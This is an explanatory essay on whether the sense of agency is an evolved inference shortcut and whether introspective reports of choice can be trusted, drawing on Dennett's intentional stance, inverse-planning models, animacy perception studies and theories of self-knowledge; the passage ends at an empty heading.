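# Is the sense of agency an evolved inference shortcut, and can reports of one's own choices be trusted?

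## What does it mean to say the sense of agency is an inference shortcut?

The sense of agency is the experience or belief that one is the source of an action and its effects. Psychologists study it through experiments on movement, timing and control, while philosophers approach it through older questions about free will and self-knowledge. The term is fairly recent. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science credits Maine de Biran, an early nineteenth-century French philosopher, with what seems to be the earliest account of agency as a distinct experience. One proposal is that this experience comes from the way people predict one another. They do this with little effort, by ascribing goals, beliefs and choices to others, and they may see themselves as agents because they apply the same method to themselves. The sense of agency would then be the product of an inference shortcut, a low-effort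 method that reaches usually useful conclusions without working through the full causal detail.

A café customer who usually drinks coffee in the afternoon orders tea today because she wants to sleep tonight and believes coffee would prevent it. She is an agent, meaning a system that uses its goals and information to choose among actions by their expected results. Many philosophers also require what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes as the standard theory's condition, that an agent's desires, beliefs and intentions cause its movements in the right way. The customer meets this condition too, but philosophers dispute whether simpler organisms have desires, beliefs or intentions at all.

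When a woman orders tea, the words seem to be hers without her giving it a thought. This is the feeling of agency. If the waiter comes back and asks who ordered the tea, she makes a judgement of agency when she considers the question and answers that she did. Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss (2013), in *The experience of agency*, describe the feeling as an automatic registration that needs no concepts. The judgement is a belief based on the feeling as well as context and background knowledge. The two can conflict. In anarchic hand syndrome, which can follow damage to the frontal lobes, one hand grasps objects or undoes buttons against the patient's wishes. The patient can still judge that the movements are their own without feeling that they are. Mylopoulos and Shepherd, in *Agentive Phenomenology*, quote a typical remark: "I know it's me, it just doesn't feel like me."

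A friend at the table asks the customer why she is having tea, and she replies that she decided against coffee because it keeps her awake. Her reply is an introspective report of choice, which is a statement about her own action or decision, made as if from direct knowledge. It seems to conflict with determinism, the view that earlier causes fix every event, including her order. Compatibilists think free choice can exist even if determinism is true, and incompatibilists disagree. The writer Sam Harris, who thinks free will does not exist, uses almost the same example in his book *Free Will* (2012). In a passage reproduced on the website Sloww, Harris has coffee and grants that "I was free to have what I wanted", but denies that he consciously chose it, because events in his brain had already determined the choice. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, a compatibilist, argues in *Reflections on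 Sam Harris' "Free Will"* that Harris underestimates and misinterprets compatibilism.

### Four claims

Arguments that begin with prediction and end with the unreality of choice pass through four claims.

1. Treating other people as agents is an efficient way to predict them.
2. People apply the same model to themselves.
3. Reports of choice are therefore unreliable.
4. Choices are therefore not real.

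The agent model is a way of predicting what something will do by ascribing goals, beliefs and choices to it instead of tracking its physical workings. The self-application thesis is that people also use this model to understand their own choices.

The forum post *Agency is bugs and uncertainty* slides down the whole list in a few paragraphs. It suggests that agency is often a manifestation of an observer's failure to predict. For example, video game characters look less like agents the better a player can anticipate them. The post then tentatively extends this to self-knowledge, suggesting that a person with full introspection would probably ascribe much less agency to themselves. By the end, it describes deliberate choice and free will as "useful, if illusory, concepts". Several readers objected that predictable things can be agents too. One had written a simulated robot that hunts for food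 particles, and credited it with limited agency despite knowing exactly how it worked. The objection is sound on the definition above, because a customer who orders tea every day at four is perfectly predictable but still selects it because of what she wants and believes.

Each step on the list needs its own support, including the step from predicting others to understanding oneself. A waiter who guesses that the customer wants to sleep tonight avoids the impossible job of modelling her brain, but this does not show how she knows what she is doing. He has only her face, words and habits as evidence, whereas she also has the signals that pass between her brain and her muscles, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes as fundamentally private. *The Phenomenology of Agency* (Bayne, 2008) sets out two families of explanation. In one, a central interpretive system makes sense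 of a person's own behaviour much as it would somebody else's. In the other, the systems that control movement compare the feedback they predict with the feedback that arrives, largely independently of any story the person tells about herself. The efficiency of the agent model does not settle which explanation is right, and both processes could be at work.

If the self-application thesis is true, however, the customer has no direct view of why she ordered tea, and she works out her reason as she would work out a friend's. She knows that she slept badly, that coffee after lunch keeps her awake, and that she has just ordered tea instead, so she concludes that she ordered it in order to sleep. She may well be right, and she has more evidence than anyone else in the room. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people gave reasons that could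 not have been the ones they acted on, and concluded that such reports rest on self-interpretation. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Nisbett and Wilson thought this quite compatible with people often naming the actual causes of what they do. Self-interpretation can produce errors, but researchers have to measure how often it does.

Now suppose her explanation about sleep is false, and she ordered tea because the person ahead of her in the queue did. Two drinks were still on offer, something in her settled on one, and tea came as a result. She can be mistaken about what caused her selection only if she made one. If she had forgotten the whole exchange by the time the cup arrived, she could not report her choice, but she would still have made it. A similar reply applies to the psychologist Daniel Wegner's argument that the experience of consciously willing an action is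 an illusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the sense of agency may not match the exercise of agency, even if conscious intentions tend to cause the actions people intend.

People may treat the last two claims as one because the last entails the one before it. If nobody ever chose anything, every report of the form "I chose" would be false. A claim may also give some support to the next without entailing it. For example, if waiters tend to overlook how a queue influences what customers order, a customer who applies the waiters' model to herself will probably overlook that influence too.

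### Inferred, inaccurate and illusory

A perception can be inferred and still usually be right, as with seeing depth. Each retina receives a flat image, and the visual system computes distance from cues such as the slight difference between the two eyes' images, or the way near objects cover far ones. The customer sees her cup as nearer than the sugar bowl only because of this processing, which she is unaware of while it happens, and the cup is in fact nearer. The step from self-application to unreliability is appealing partly because "inferred" can sound like "made up".

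An illusion is an experience that presents something as being so when it is not. A skilful mural of a corridor on the café wall would give her one, because the cues that helped her judge the cup's distance would make the flat wall look deep. "Inaccurate" is a broader term that also applies to judgements and reports. In the Müller-Lyer figure, arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, even to someone who has just measured them and correctly judges them equal. Bayne uses this figure to argue that the experience of agency can also conflict with what a person believes about it. A report can also be wrong when the experience is accurate, as when she sees the cup perfectly well but misstates its distance. So a false report of agency does not, on its own, establish that the experience behind it was an illusion.

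The parallel with vision has some theoretical support in Synofzik and colleagues' account of agency, which draws on research on object perception. In object perception, no single cue is good enough under all conditions, and the brain weights each one by its reliability. They propose that internal predictions of one's own movement usually carry the most weight in the sense of agency, because they are the fastest and least noisy source. When those predictions are weak or imprecise, visual feedback and the outcome of the action count for more. If they are right, the sense of agency should be accurate in most ordinary circumstances and fail when someone has made the cues misleading, as many experimenters roughly try to do.

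How much a failure proves depends on its kind, and Bayne distinguishes superficial error from deep error. Superficial error occurs when the mechanism behind the experience misfires. William James described a patient who closed his eyes and tried to raise an anaesthetised arm while something held it down. When he opened his eyes, he was surprised that the arm had not moved. Deep error occurs when the mechanism works normally, in normal surroundings, and the experience is false anyway. Some philosophers believe this of colour, arguing that objects look as if they have simple, intrinsic colours but nothing really has them. An experimenter can demonstrate superficial error by producing it, but demonstrating deep error also requires an argument about what the experience presents. The more content we attribute to the experience, the more ways it can be false. A feeling whose whole content is "I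 am doing this" will usually be accurate, while one whose content is "nothing before this moment settled what I would do" runs a much greater risk of being false.

### Six things a person may report

Mylopoulos and Shepherd collect definitions of "sense of agency" in terms of control, authorship, initiating an action and causing its consequences, and they suggest retiring the phrase. In its place they propose six clusters of experience, including purposiveness, freedom and the sense that an action is one's own. Experiences are harder to check than statements, and the customer could make at least six different statements about her tea.

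| Report | What would make it true | A case in which it would be false |
|---|---|---|
| "I did it" | Her own intention produced the order | Her friend ordered for her |
| "I controlled the result" | What arrived depended on what she ordered | The coffee machine has failed and everyone gets tea |
| "I decided at that moment" | Her selection became final at the time she gives | She had settled on tea before she reached the café |
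| "I chose this option" | The option she names is the one she selected | She selected green tea and now takes the black tea in front of her for her choice |
| "I chose it for this reason" | The reason she gives led her to select tea | She was copying the person ahead of her |
| "I could have chosen otherwise" | Coffee was open to her, in a sense that needs spelling out | The café has never sold coffee |

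Evidence against one of these claims may not count against the others. With the coffee machine out of order, she still placed the order and chose tea, but neither affected what she got. Christensen and Grunbaum (2018), in *Sense of Agency for Movements*, criticise other researchers for often shifting between control of bodily movements and control of external events, and say that all the standard experiments study control of external events. Results from those experiments therefore bear more directly on "I controlled the result" than on "I did it". *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* (2026) adds decision-level agency to the levels of action and outcome, and finds that research has focused more on actions and outcomes than on decisions.

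Control over a result also comes in degrees. Suppose the customer gets tea nine times in ten when she orders tea and one time in ten when she orders coffee. Ordering tea raises her chance of getting it by eighty percentage points, so she has a good deal of control. If she gets tea nine times in ten whatever she orders, she has no control. She will still nearly always get tea on the days she wants it, and may well feel that she brought it about.

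Her report of when she decided can be wrong in two ways. She may give the wrong moment, or there may have been no single moment of decision because her preference for tea strengthened gradually on the walk over. In the second case she still decided, although she is wrong about when.

Reasons are harder to establish, because a reason must have led to the choice in the right way. Having sleep in mind when she ordered tea does not make it the customer's reason, even if it would have been a good one. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope, and who is so unnerved by the thought that he loosens his grip. His wish caused the movement, but he did not let go for that reason. Similarly, worry about a sleepless night might fluster the customer into saying "tea" when she meant to say "decaf". People also confabulate, which means they sincerely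 explain their own behaviour without drawing on knowledge of its cause. A confabulated reason can be true by luck, so showing that someone confabulated does not show that she was wrong.

"I could have chosen otherwise" is the only report in the table whose meaning is disputed. The online essay *contra sam harris on free will* (2026), which also uses coffee and tea as an example, separates two readings. On the first, a person could have chosen differently if something relevant had been different, for example if a doctor had told them to give up coffee. On the second, they could have chosen differently even if the universe were rewound to exactly the same state. Determinism rules out the second reading but is compatible with the first. Random quantum events in the brain might make the second true, but it is hard to see how they would give the customer any more say over her order.

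Why Evolution Is True's *There's no free will* (2011) quotes a piece in which Harris argues that saying one "could have done otherwise" is merely thinking so after doing whatever one did. That seems too quick for the first reading of the phrase, which people can test by telling the customer that the tea has run out and seeing whether she orders something else.

It is less clear which reading matches the experience of choosing. Mylopoulos and Shepherd contrast the philosopher C. A. Campbell, who found on introspection that it lay with him "quite absolutely" which of two open possibilities he adopted, with Adolf Grünbaum, who held that the feeling shows only that a different motive would have led to a different act. Deery and Nahmias report in *The Experience of Free Agency* (2023) that the few experiments that ask ordinary people have found support for both readings. They think the answer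 matters a great deal, because if choosing normally feels the way the rewind reading describes, and human beings have no such power, then people are under an illusion for most of their waking lives. That would be deep error in Bayne's sense, but it would affect only the last line of the table. The customer could be wrong about the rewind and still be right that she ordered the tea and about why she did.

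## Why is it efficient to treat others as agents?

A waiter can often predict what a regular customer will order while knowing nothing about her brain. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, explained such predictions by describing three ways to predict a chess-playing computer's moves. From the physical stance, a human opponent uses the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. This would work in principle, but there are far too many variables to track, so people mostly save it for breakdowns, such as when the machine is unplugged. From the design stance, the opponent relies on what each part is supposed to do. If she knows the program, she can work out its next move by following the instructions, as long as the computer runs properly. From the intentional stance, she uses the agent model. She assumes that the computer has goals, such as checkmate, and information, such as where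 the pieces stand, and asks what the most rational move would be. This takes the least work but is the riskiest, because the prediction fails if the computer malfunctions or if its program is bad at chess.

The intentional stance works on animals too. If a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, anybody can tell which way it will go without having studied mice. Dennett explains this by natural selection. Creatures that survive tend to respond to dangers and opportunities in ways that suit their needs, so an observer who knows what they need and what they can perceive can roughly predict their behavior. Dennett thought this would hold even for creatures quite unlike us on another planet.

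In 1971 Dennett called the choice of stance pragmatic. He said that people can predict a computer's behavior by ascribing beliefs to it, but did not claim that it really has them. This left open whether the agent model describes anything real or is just a convenient fiction.

### Real patterns

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, approached that question through pictures made of 900 dots. A program printed alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots to form five black bars, then added random errors. Sending such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, one to say whether each dot is black or white. A picture with few errors can instead be sent as an instruction for the bars and a list of the wrong dots. If nine dots are wrong and each position takes about ten bits to give, the list takes only about 90 bits. The noisiest picture has so many errors that mentioning the bars saves nothing. Dennett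 proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

The Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, runs on a grid of cells that are on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly three neighbours on turns on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell turns off. In principle, one could build a computer out of these cells, and therefore a chess player, although it might need some ten trillion of them. One observer could predict the chess player's moves by applying the rule to every cell for hundreds of thousands of ticks. Another, who had realised that the cells were playing chess, could predict the likely move in her head by working out which was best.

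The physics of the Game of Life fits in a sentence, and nothing in it is random or hidden, so an observer who applies the rule is never wrong. But to apply it, she has to record trillions of cells and calculate what each will do. Using the agent model saves her that work. Similarly, we can predict that a man will duck if somebody throws a brick at him without following the light from the brick to his eyes and the signals from there to his muscles.

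The agent model is often imprecise. Dennett estimates that in chess it can usually rule out only ninety per cent of the legal moves. In a position with thirty legal moves, this leaves three, which still makes it much easier to plan a reply.

The same behaviour can contain more than one real pattern in this sense. Dennett imagines Brown and Jones, who predict a woman called Ella using different accounts of her beliefs. Both do well in the long run, though each is sometimes right where the other is wrong, and Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which account gives her real beliefs. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a mathematical treatment based only on a system's outward behaviour, likewise accepts that there are generally many ways to interpret a system as an agent. Some interpretations are still better than others. Dennett remarks that people have made money by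 selling the patterns astrologers find in events, but never by betting on them.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah raised a different difficulty in a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021). If calling something an agent just means that the intentional stance reliably predicts its behaviour, we still need to know why the stance works and whether it will keep working in new circumstances. Shah was concerned with AI systems, but the question applies to people too. Dennett's answer is that selection favours well-designed behaviour, and that this behaviour can follow a rule that isn't written down anywhere in the brain, just as a bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them. So the agent model's success is evidence that people's behaviour is orderly, but weaker evidence about the mechanisms that produce it.

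### Counting the bits

An invented example shows how large the saving can be. A man takes twenty steps across a café floor marked out as a grid, each step north, south, east or west. If all four directions are equally likely, each step takes two bits to record, so the whole walk takes 40 bits.

Suppose there are eight places he might be heading for. Naming one takes three bits, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Somebody who knows his destination and the layout of the room can guess each step by asking what would bring him closer. Assume she is right 90% of the time, or on 18 steps out of 20.

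Her guesses do not remove all the uncertainty. In an efficient code, an event with probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits, so likely events are cheap and surprises are expensive. A step that she expects has a probability of 0.9 and costs about 0.15 bits. The other three directions share the remaining 0.1, so a step in one of them costs about 4.9 bits. The total is

3 + (18 × 0.15) + (2 × 4.9) ≈ 16 bits.

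Using the goal has saved 24 bits, and well over half of the remaining bits go to the two steps she couldn't predict from it. If knowing the goal had let her predict only nine of the twenty steps, the description would have taken slightly more than 40 bits, and she would have done better to list the steps. Goals are also a poor way to describe very short walks. Listing two steps takes only four bits, and naming a destination already takes three.

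This calculation leaves out what a waiter must already know, which is the layout of the room and how to work out routes across it. But the waiter only has to learn this once and can then use it for every customer. The agent model is efficient largely because it is general. People can reason about goals in the same way for strangers, friends, mice and chess computers, changing only the goals and knowledge they attribute to each.

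### Inferring a goal from a path

In practice nobody tells the waiter where the man is going, and he has to infer the goal from the steps. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, model this as planning in reverse. A planner starts with a goal and works out actions, while an observer starts with actions and works out the goal using Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

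P(goal) is how likely the goal was before anyone moved. P(actions | goal) is how likely a person with that goal is to move this way, given the walls and other obstacles. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer multiplies these two probabilities for every possible goal and then scales the results to add up to one.

Suppose a customer gets up from her table, and the waiter thinks there is a 60% chance that she is going to the counter and a 40% chance that she is leaving. Her first step has a probability of 0.9 if she is leaving and 0.3 if she is going to the counter. Multiplying these by the waiter's initial estimates gives 0.36 for leaving and 0.18 for the counter, so the chance that she is leaving rises to about 67%. A second step with the same probabilities would raise it to about 86%.

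Baker and colleagues calculated the probabilities of actions by assuming that every move takes an agent a little effort until it reaches its goal, and that it usually but not always chooses the option requiring the least effort. They then compared the model with human judgement. Sixteen people watched a dot move through a simple maze containing three marked goals, after being told that it was an intelligent alien heading for one of them. Whenever the animation paused, they rated how likely each goal was.

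Their ratings took account of routes that the dot could have taken but did not. In some mazes, the wall had a gap that gave the quickest route to goal B. When the dot went round the wall instead, people rated B as a less likely goal. When the wall had no gap, the same movements did not lower their ratings of B.

The best version of the model allowed the dot's goal to change occasionally, and its predictions correlated with people's average ratings at 0.97. A version with a single fixed goal reached 0.82. But a crude rule that used only the dot's latest move reached 0.96. The rule and the full model agree about most paths. They differ when the latest move is ambiguous but the earlier ones are not, and in those cases people did use the earlier moves. So people can reason in roughly the way the model describes, although much of the time a simpler method would give them the same answer. Baker,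 Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) later extended the approach, in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, to infer what someone wants, believes and can see from how they move.

### Agents made of cardboard

The participants in the maze study knew that the dot was meant to be an agent. Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, gave their first group of viewers no such hint. In their film of about two and a half minutes, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They showed it twice to the group, 34 undergraduate women, and asked them to write down what happened.

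Only one of the 34 people in the first group described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she eventually called the large triangle "he". The others described living things, mostly people, though two saw birds. Nineteen told a connected story, typically about two men fighting over a woman. Heider and Simmel then asked a second group of 36 what kind of person each shape was, and 35 of them called the large triangle something like aggressive, mean or a bully. A third group watched the film backwards, and nearly all of them still described human actions, but their stories varied much more. The questions for the last two groups assumed that the shapes were people, so the first group provides the best evidence.

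Heider and Simmel used words like "chases" and "fight" in their own summary of the film, explaining that a purely geometrical one would be too complicated. This fits the bit-counting argument. They had moved the cardboard shapes by hand, frame by frame, to produce scenes that look like chases and fights, so the pattern viewers saw was real, and a description in terms of goals was bound to be short. Viewers did not have to believe that a triangle can be a bully, just as readers of a novel do not have to believe that its characters are real. But the impression is hard to suppress, and Baker and colleagues cite a study in which adults formed it even after being instructed not to.

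Infants seem to expect moving shapes to act efficiently. In a 1995 experiment, György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and their colleagues repeatedly showed twelve-month-olds a small circle jumping over a block to reach a large circle, then took the block away. Infants tend to look longer at things they do not expect, and these infants looked longer when the small circle made the same jump, now unnecessary, than when it went straight across. Infants who had seen the circle jump when the block was never in its way showed no such difference. This suggests that the first group had understood the jump as a way to reach the large circle, rather than simply learning that the small circle jumps.

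According to Baker and colleagues, this research found similar expectations in infants between six and twelve months old, who could use any two of the goal, the action and the surroundings to infer the third. Gergely and Csibra do not think infants need to understand beliefs to do this. They propose that infants begin with a simpler version of the agent model, containing only goals, actions and physical constraints, and add mental states later. Liu and Spelke (2016) still consider the origins of this ability an open question.

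### When false alarms are cheap

Evolution may also have led people to see more agents than there are. A reader replying to *Agency is bugs and uncertainty* suggested that our ancestors saw agency in the sun, storms and volcanoes because mistaking a lifeless thing for an agent is safer than the reverse.

Suppose a walker hears a rustle in the grass, which could be a predator or the wind. Ignoring a predator would do 99 units of harm, and running from the wind would do 1. If the probability of a predator is *p*, ignoring the rustle has an expected harm of 99*p*, and running has an expected harm of 1 − *p*. Running is better when 99*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means whenever *p* is above 1%. If the probability is 5%, for example, the expected harm is 4.95 from ignoring the rustle and 0.95 from running, so running is better on average even though the rustle is just the wind nineteen times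 out of twenty.

The psychologist Justin Barrett proposed that evolution has met this need with a "hyperactive agency detection device", a part of the mind that detects agents on slight evidence. This fits findings that viewers of simple animations see agents quickly and find it hard not to, and that the ability appears in the first year of life. Gao, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *The Cognitive Architecture of Perceived Animacy*, also model part of the process as a fast visual search for goal-directed movement, which feeds a more selective process that infers the agent's intentions.

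None of this shows that the detector is hyperactive. That would take evidence of frequent false alarms, and much of the evidence points to a detector that is quite discriminating. According to Beier and Carey (2013), twelve-month-olds treat a geometric figure as an agent when, for instance, it repeatedly approaches the same end point by different paths or moves efficiently around obstacles. These are good signs of a real agent. Infants will also follow the "gaze" of a faceless object, but only after it has beeped and flashed in response to the sounds they make. Adults can do better still. In *Mental inference*, participants who watched a few seconds of film in the style of Heider and Simmel accurately judged what kind of mind a moving shape had.

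The evidence that such a detector is dedicated to agents is also mixed. Gao and colleagues combine specific assumptions about social agents with general limits on perception, memory and attention, so only part of their model is specialised. The argument that missing a predator is worse than running needlessly does not require a specialised detector either. A walker who estimated probabilities perfectly, using the same methods she uses for everything else, would still run at a 5% chance of a predator. She could do so while thinking that it was probably the wind. To explain why people believed in storm gods, we must also assume that evolution built the caution into perception or belief, and not just into behaviour.

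### Is agency just a failure to predict?

The LessWrong post *Agency is bugs and uncertainty*, by shminux, goes further than the reader who said that people misattribute agency to storms. If agency is a failure to predict, it always depends on the observer, so the post concludes that there is no absolute difference between true and apparent agency. For example, a tornado that keeps turning up wherever you flee will seem to be after you.

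Several replies brought up dice, coins or cards, which are an obvious problem for this view. Nobody can predict the next roll of a die, but few people think the die is trying to do anything. The post partly answers this by saying that expecting something to behave randomly is itself a prediction, and that the appearance of agency comes from being unable to make any useful prediction at all. But a loaded die would meet that stricter condition for a player who had no idea how it was loaded, since she could not even give the odds, and it still would not look like an agent.

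Like the simulated food-hunting robot, a chess program presents the opposite problem. Even if its programmer can calculate every move, the program will find another way to go after her king when she blocks its attack. A reply to the forum question *What is an agent in reductionist materialism?* proposes roughly this as an objective test, in which a system has a goal if it would have acted differently in different circumstances to reach the same end. The program passes this test no matter who is watching. Its programmer also has good reason to keep using the agent model when she plays against it. Dennett points out that a person can consistently take the intentional stance as the computer's opponent, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it.

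Failing to predict people can even make us stop treating them as agents. Dennett notes that when the intentional stance predicts someone too poorly, we may drop it and look for patterns in their responses instead, as he thought asylum attendants sometimes did. In a similar example from the post, a nurse told shminux that staff learn to treat difficult patients less like agents and more like an algorithm that needs debugging. If unpredictability produced the appearance of agency, difficult patients should seem more like agents than easy ones.

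In a later comment, shminux calls agency a black-box description that people use when they are not looking at the mechanism. This is more plausible, and it explains why the waiter relies on the agent model while a brain surgeon might not. But ignorance of the mechanism only explains why people would want a shortcut, not why this one works on customers and chess programs but not on dice.

### Agent or device?

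Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a formal test. They moved a triangle around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons, and compared two ways of describing its path. As a device, the triangle reacts only to its last move and whatever is in front of it. As an agent, it heads for one of the balloons, with some mistakes. If both descriptions start out equally likely, then

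P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) ÷ [P(path | agent) + P(path | device)].

A path that is more probable under a description also takes fewer bits to record with it, and each bit of difference doubles the odds. These are the results of Orseau and colleagues, converted into bits:

| Path of the triangle | Bits as a device | Bits as an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 | Device |
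| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 29 | 66 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 26 | 16 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 121 | 104 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 93 | 44 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

The triangle that goes straight to a balloon is easy to predict, yet the odds are nearly a thousand to one that it is an agent. Shminux's view would suggest the reverse. The random path is more like the dice. Its probability of 0.92 suggests a fairly clear case of a device, but listing its hundred steps one by one would take only 200 bits, so neither the agent description nor the device description is any good. The test compares only those two, and the device description is slightly less bad.

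The results also depend on which kinds of agent the observer considers. The path that switches balloons takes 44 bits to describe if agents can change their minds, but 133 if they cannot, and then the device description is shorter. The observer's computing power matters too. Orseau and colleagues warn that if a device's calculations count against it but an agent's planning does not, almost everything may start to look like an agent. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more generally that whether something counts as an agent depends on a frame of reference, and suggests that the frame could be chosen for its predictive power. This relativity is weaker than shminux's, because the path determines the answer once the observer has settled on her assumptions.

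Sometimes the two descriptions are almost equally short. A thermostat can be described as a device that starts heating when the room is too cold, or as an agent that wants to keep the room at the right temperature. A more serious limitation is that the test uses only behaviour. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can choose strong moves by reacting to the position, without searching ahead, but it is far easier to describe it as trying to win than to list its numerical settings. The agent model can therefore be the most efficient way to predict a system that never compares the expected results of its actions. Similarly, a waiter can correctly predict that a customer will order tea without knowing whether she weighed it against coffee or ordered it out of habit.

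## Do people understand themselves with the model they use for others?

According to the self-application thesis, people understand their own choices by applying the agent model they use for others. For example, a customer seems to know straight away how she settled on tea, while her waiter may be unable to tell, but on this view she finds out much as he would, by applying the model to whatever evidence she has. Its defenders disagree about what that evidence is and how people came to apply the model to themselves. Some opponents think people understand themselves first and use that to understand other people, while others think the mind has a separate mechanism for detecting its own states.

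### One theory for everyone

A "theory of mind" is a person's working assumptions about minds, for example that people who have looked inside a box know what is in it. The psychologist Alison Gopnik (1993), in *How we know our minds*, argued that people apply a single theory of mind to themselves and everyone else. On this view, a child infers what her brother thinks from these assumptions and from what he has seen and done, and she infers what she herself thinks in the same way. At about four, children come to understand that beliefs represent the world and can therefore be wrong, and this changes how they describe their own minds as well as other people's.

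Gopnik argues that self-knowledge feels direct because people are experts at interpreting themselves. They have had so much practice that they no longer notice doing it, just as an experienced chess player sees at a glance that a king is in danger, although it took her years to learn how.

In *Reading One's Own Mind*, the philosophers Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich (2004) doubt that people would have enough evidence to understand themselves with the theory they use for others. Somebody sitting still can say what she is thinking about, or how she just did a sum in her head, though her behaviour gives hardly any clue to either. Gopnik suggested that people may also detect some of their inner activity in a vague way, which she called "the Cartesian buzz". Nichols and Stich cannot see how anybody could infer from this buzz that she wants to spend next Christmas in Paris. And if she could detect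 the desire itself, she would not need a theory to work out that she has it.

### Listening to oneself think

The philosopher Peter Carruthers (2009), in *How we know our own minds*, argues that people can introspect their perceptions, mental images and inner speech, but not their beliefs, desires or decisions. He thinks they work those out by applying to themselves the ability they use to read other minds, and that they interpret the evidence so quickly that they don't notice doing it.

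Suppose the words "tea today" run through the customer's head as she pictures a steaming cup. The words could express a decision, a wish or a guess about what her friend will order. She has to work out which, as the waiter would if she said them aloud, but she can also use the mental picture and her memory of what she was just thinking about. She concludes that she has decided on tea, and it feels as if she simply knows.

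This explains how people can report their thoughts while sitting still. Thoughts without words or images are harder to explain. Some people report such thoughts when the psychologist Russell Hurlburt gives them a beeper and asks what was in their minds when it sounded. Carruthers has to treat these reports as interpretations too, and the reports alone cannot show whether he is right.

### Having to explain oneself

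In *The Self as a Responding—and Responsible—Artifact* (2003), Dennett proposes that people came to describe themselves as agents because others kept asking them questions. He calls the unified self behind every intentional action a "powerful illusion" and considers it biologically sounder to say that competing processes produce only partly coherent behaviour. He explains the illusion as an evolved feature of creatures that communicate, and so can respond to requests and questions about their decisions.

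If one early human asks another why she left the trail, she might say that she saw tracks and wanted to follow them. He can then guess where she is going next and decide whether to come along. A description of her nerve cells would be useless to him, even if she could give one. To give the useful answer, she needs a simple description of herself in terms of goals and beliefs. It will probably present her as a single agent, even if several processes in her brain were pushing her toward different actions. In *Why and How Does Consciousness Seem the Way it Seems?*, Dennett (2015) argues something similar about experience in general, that other people's need for practical access to our minds shapes how those minds seem to us.

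In *The Origins of Selves*, Dennett (1989) compared the brain to a termite colony, which builds elaborate mounds and sends out raiding parties although no termite is in charge. He said people tell stories about themselves much as spiders spin webs, without working out how to do it. Listeners assume that the stories come from and describe a single agent, whom Dennett called a "center of narrative gravity".

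Dennett (2016), in *Artifactual selves*, argues that the self is like the Equator or a centre of gravity, "not an illusion, but rather an abstraction", which would give the stories a self to be true of. This is compatible with calling the self an illusion if the illusion is that of a commander inside the head. A chair's centre of gravity may lie in the empty space under the seat, but it still helps to predict whether the chair will tip over. Similarly, the customer can say "I ordered it" about her tea without being under an illusion, though she would be under one if she experienced an inner commander ordering it.

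The philosopher Jenann Ismael compares Dennett's idea to the way evolution removed God from the explanation of biological design. She thinks the termite comparison leaves out the role of people's models of themselves. Termites have no model of the colony, but people guide their actions partly by a model of themselves, so the model helps determine what they do.

### Growing into the model

The philosophers Jakob Hohwy and John Michael make this kind of steering central in *Why should any body have a self?* They start from the theory that the brain constantly predicts what its senses will deliver and revises its model of the world when a prediction is wrong. Much of what people see and hear depends on their own movements and habits, so the model has to include these, as well as the longer-lasting causes behind the habits, such as desires and character traits. Hohwy and Michael identify the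 self with this set of hidden causes.

They give the example of someone who normally likes company but keeps leaving parties early. She might be becoming introverted, or the parties might be getting worse. Suppose she thinks these equally likely and then goes to an excellent party. Her chance of leaving early is 80% if she has become introverted and 20% if she has not. If she does leave early, the probability that she has become introverted rises from 50% to 80%. The waiter used the same kind of calculation to guess where his customer was going.

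Hohwy and Michael think children develop this self-model by modelling others first. By about eighteen months, infants who watch an adult try and fail to do something tend to do what the adult was trying to do. In another study, an adult hid a toy in a box and left the room, and someone moved the toy while she was away. When she came back, pointed at the box and said "sefu", seventeen-month-olds took the word to mean the toy she wrongly thought was inside. Children this young seem to use other people's goals and beliefs to decide what to learn from them. They also adopt adults' fears, words and customs. Later, they learn to connect their feelings with causes by talking with adults about past events, such as being sad because a balloon flew away.

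A person's model of herself is part of her and affects what she does, whereas a tree stays the same whatever anyone believes about it. If believing the model can make her act as it predicts, it is not clear what would make the model accurate.

Hohwy and Michael reply that this feedback makes the model accurate. Children see adults as agents who pursue goals for reasons. By imitating those adults, they become more like the agents in their model, so it fits them better, whether they or others apply it. Adults help by treating children as agents before they quite are. The process continues later in life, for example when someone whose friends call her generous starts trying to live up to it. The model can fit a small child badly at first, as long as she learns from the people she applies it to. But people can't make just anything true of themselves. A man who thinks he is generous but never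 gives anything away will keep predicting his own behaviour wrongly, and his friends can tell him so.

The reply works better for some reports than for others. The customer can make "I'm a tea drinker" true by acting on it, but she can't now change why she ordered tea an hour ago. The same limit applies to Hohwy and Michael's own example. Researchers showed an instruction to leave the room to the right hemisphere of a woman whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected. When they asked her left hemisphere, which controlled her speech, what she was doing, she said she was getting a soda, and then she got one. This made her stated plan true, but the soda still wasn't the reason she had stood up. Fitting in with other people's model can also preserve their mistakes, such as overlooking the influence of a queue.

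### Starting from oneself

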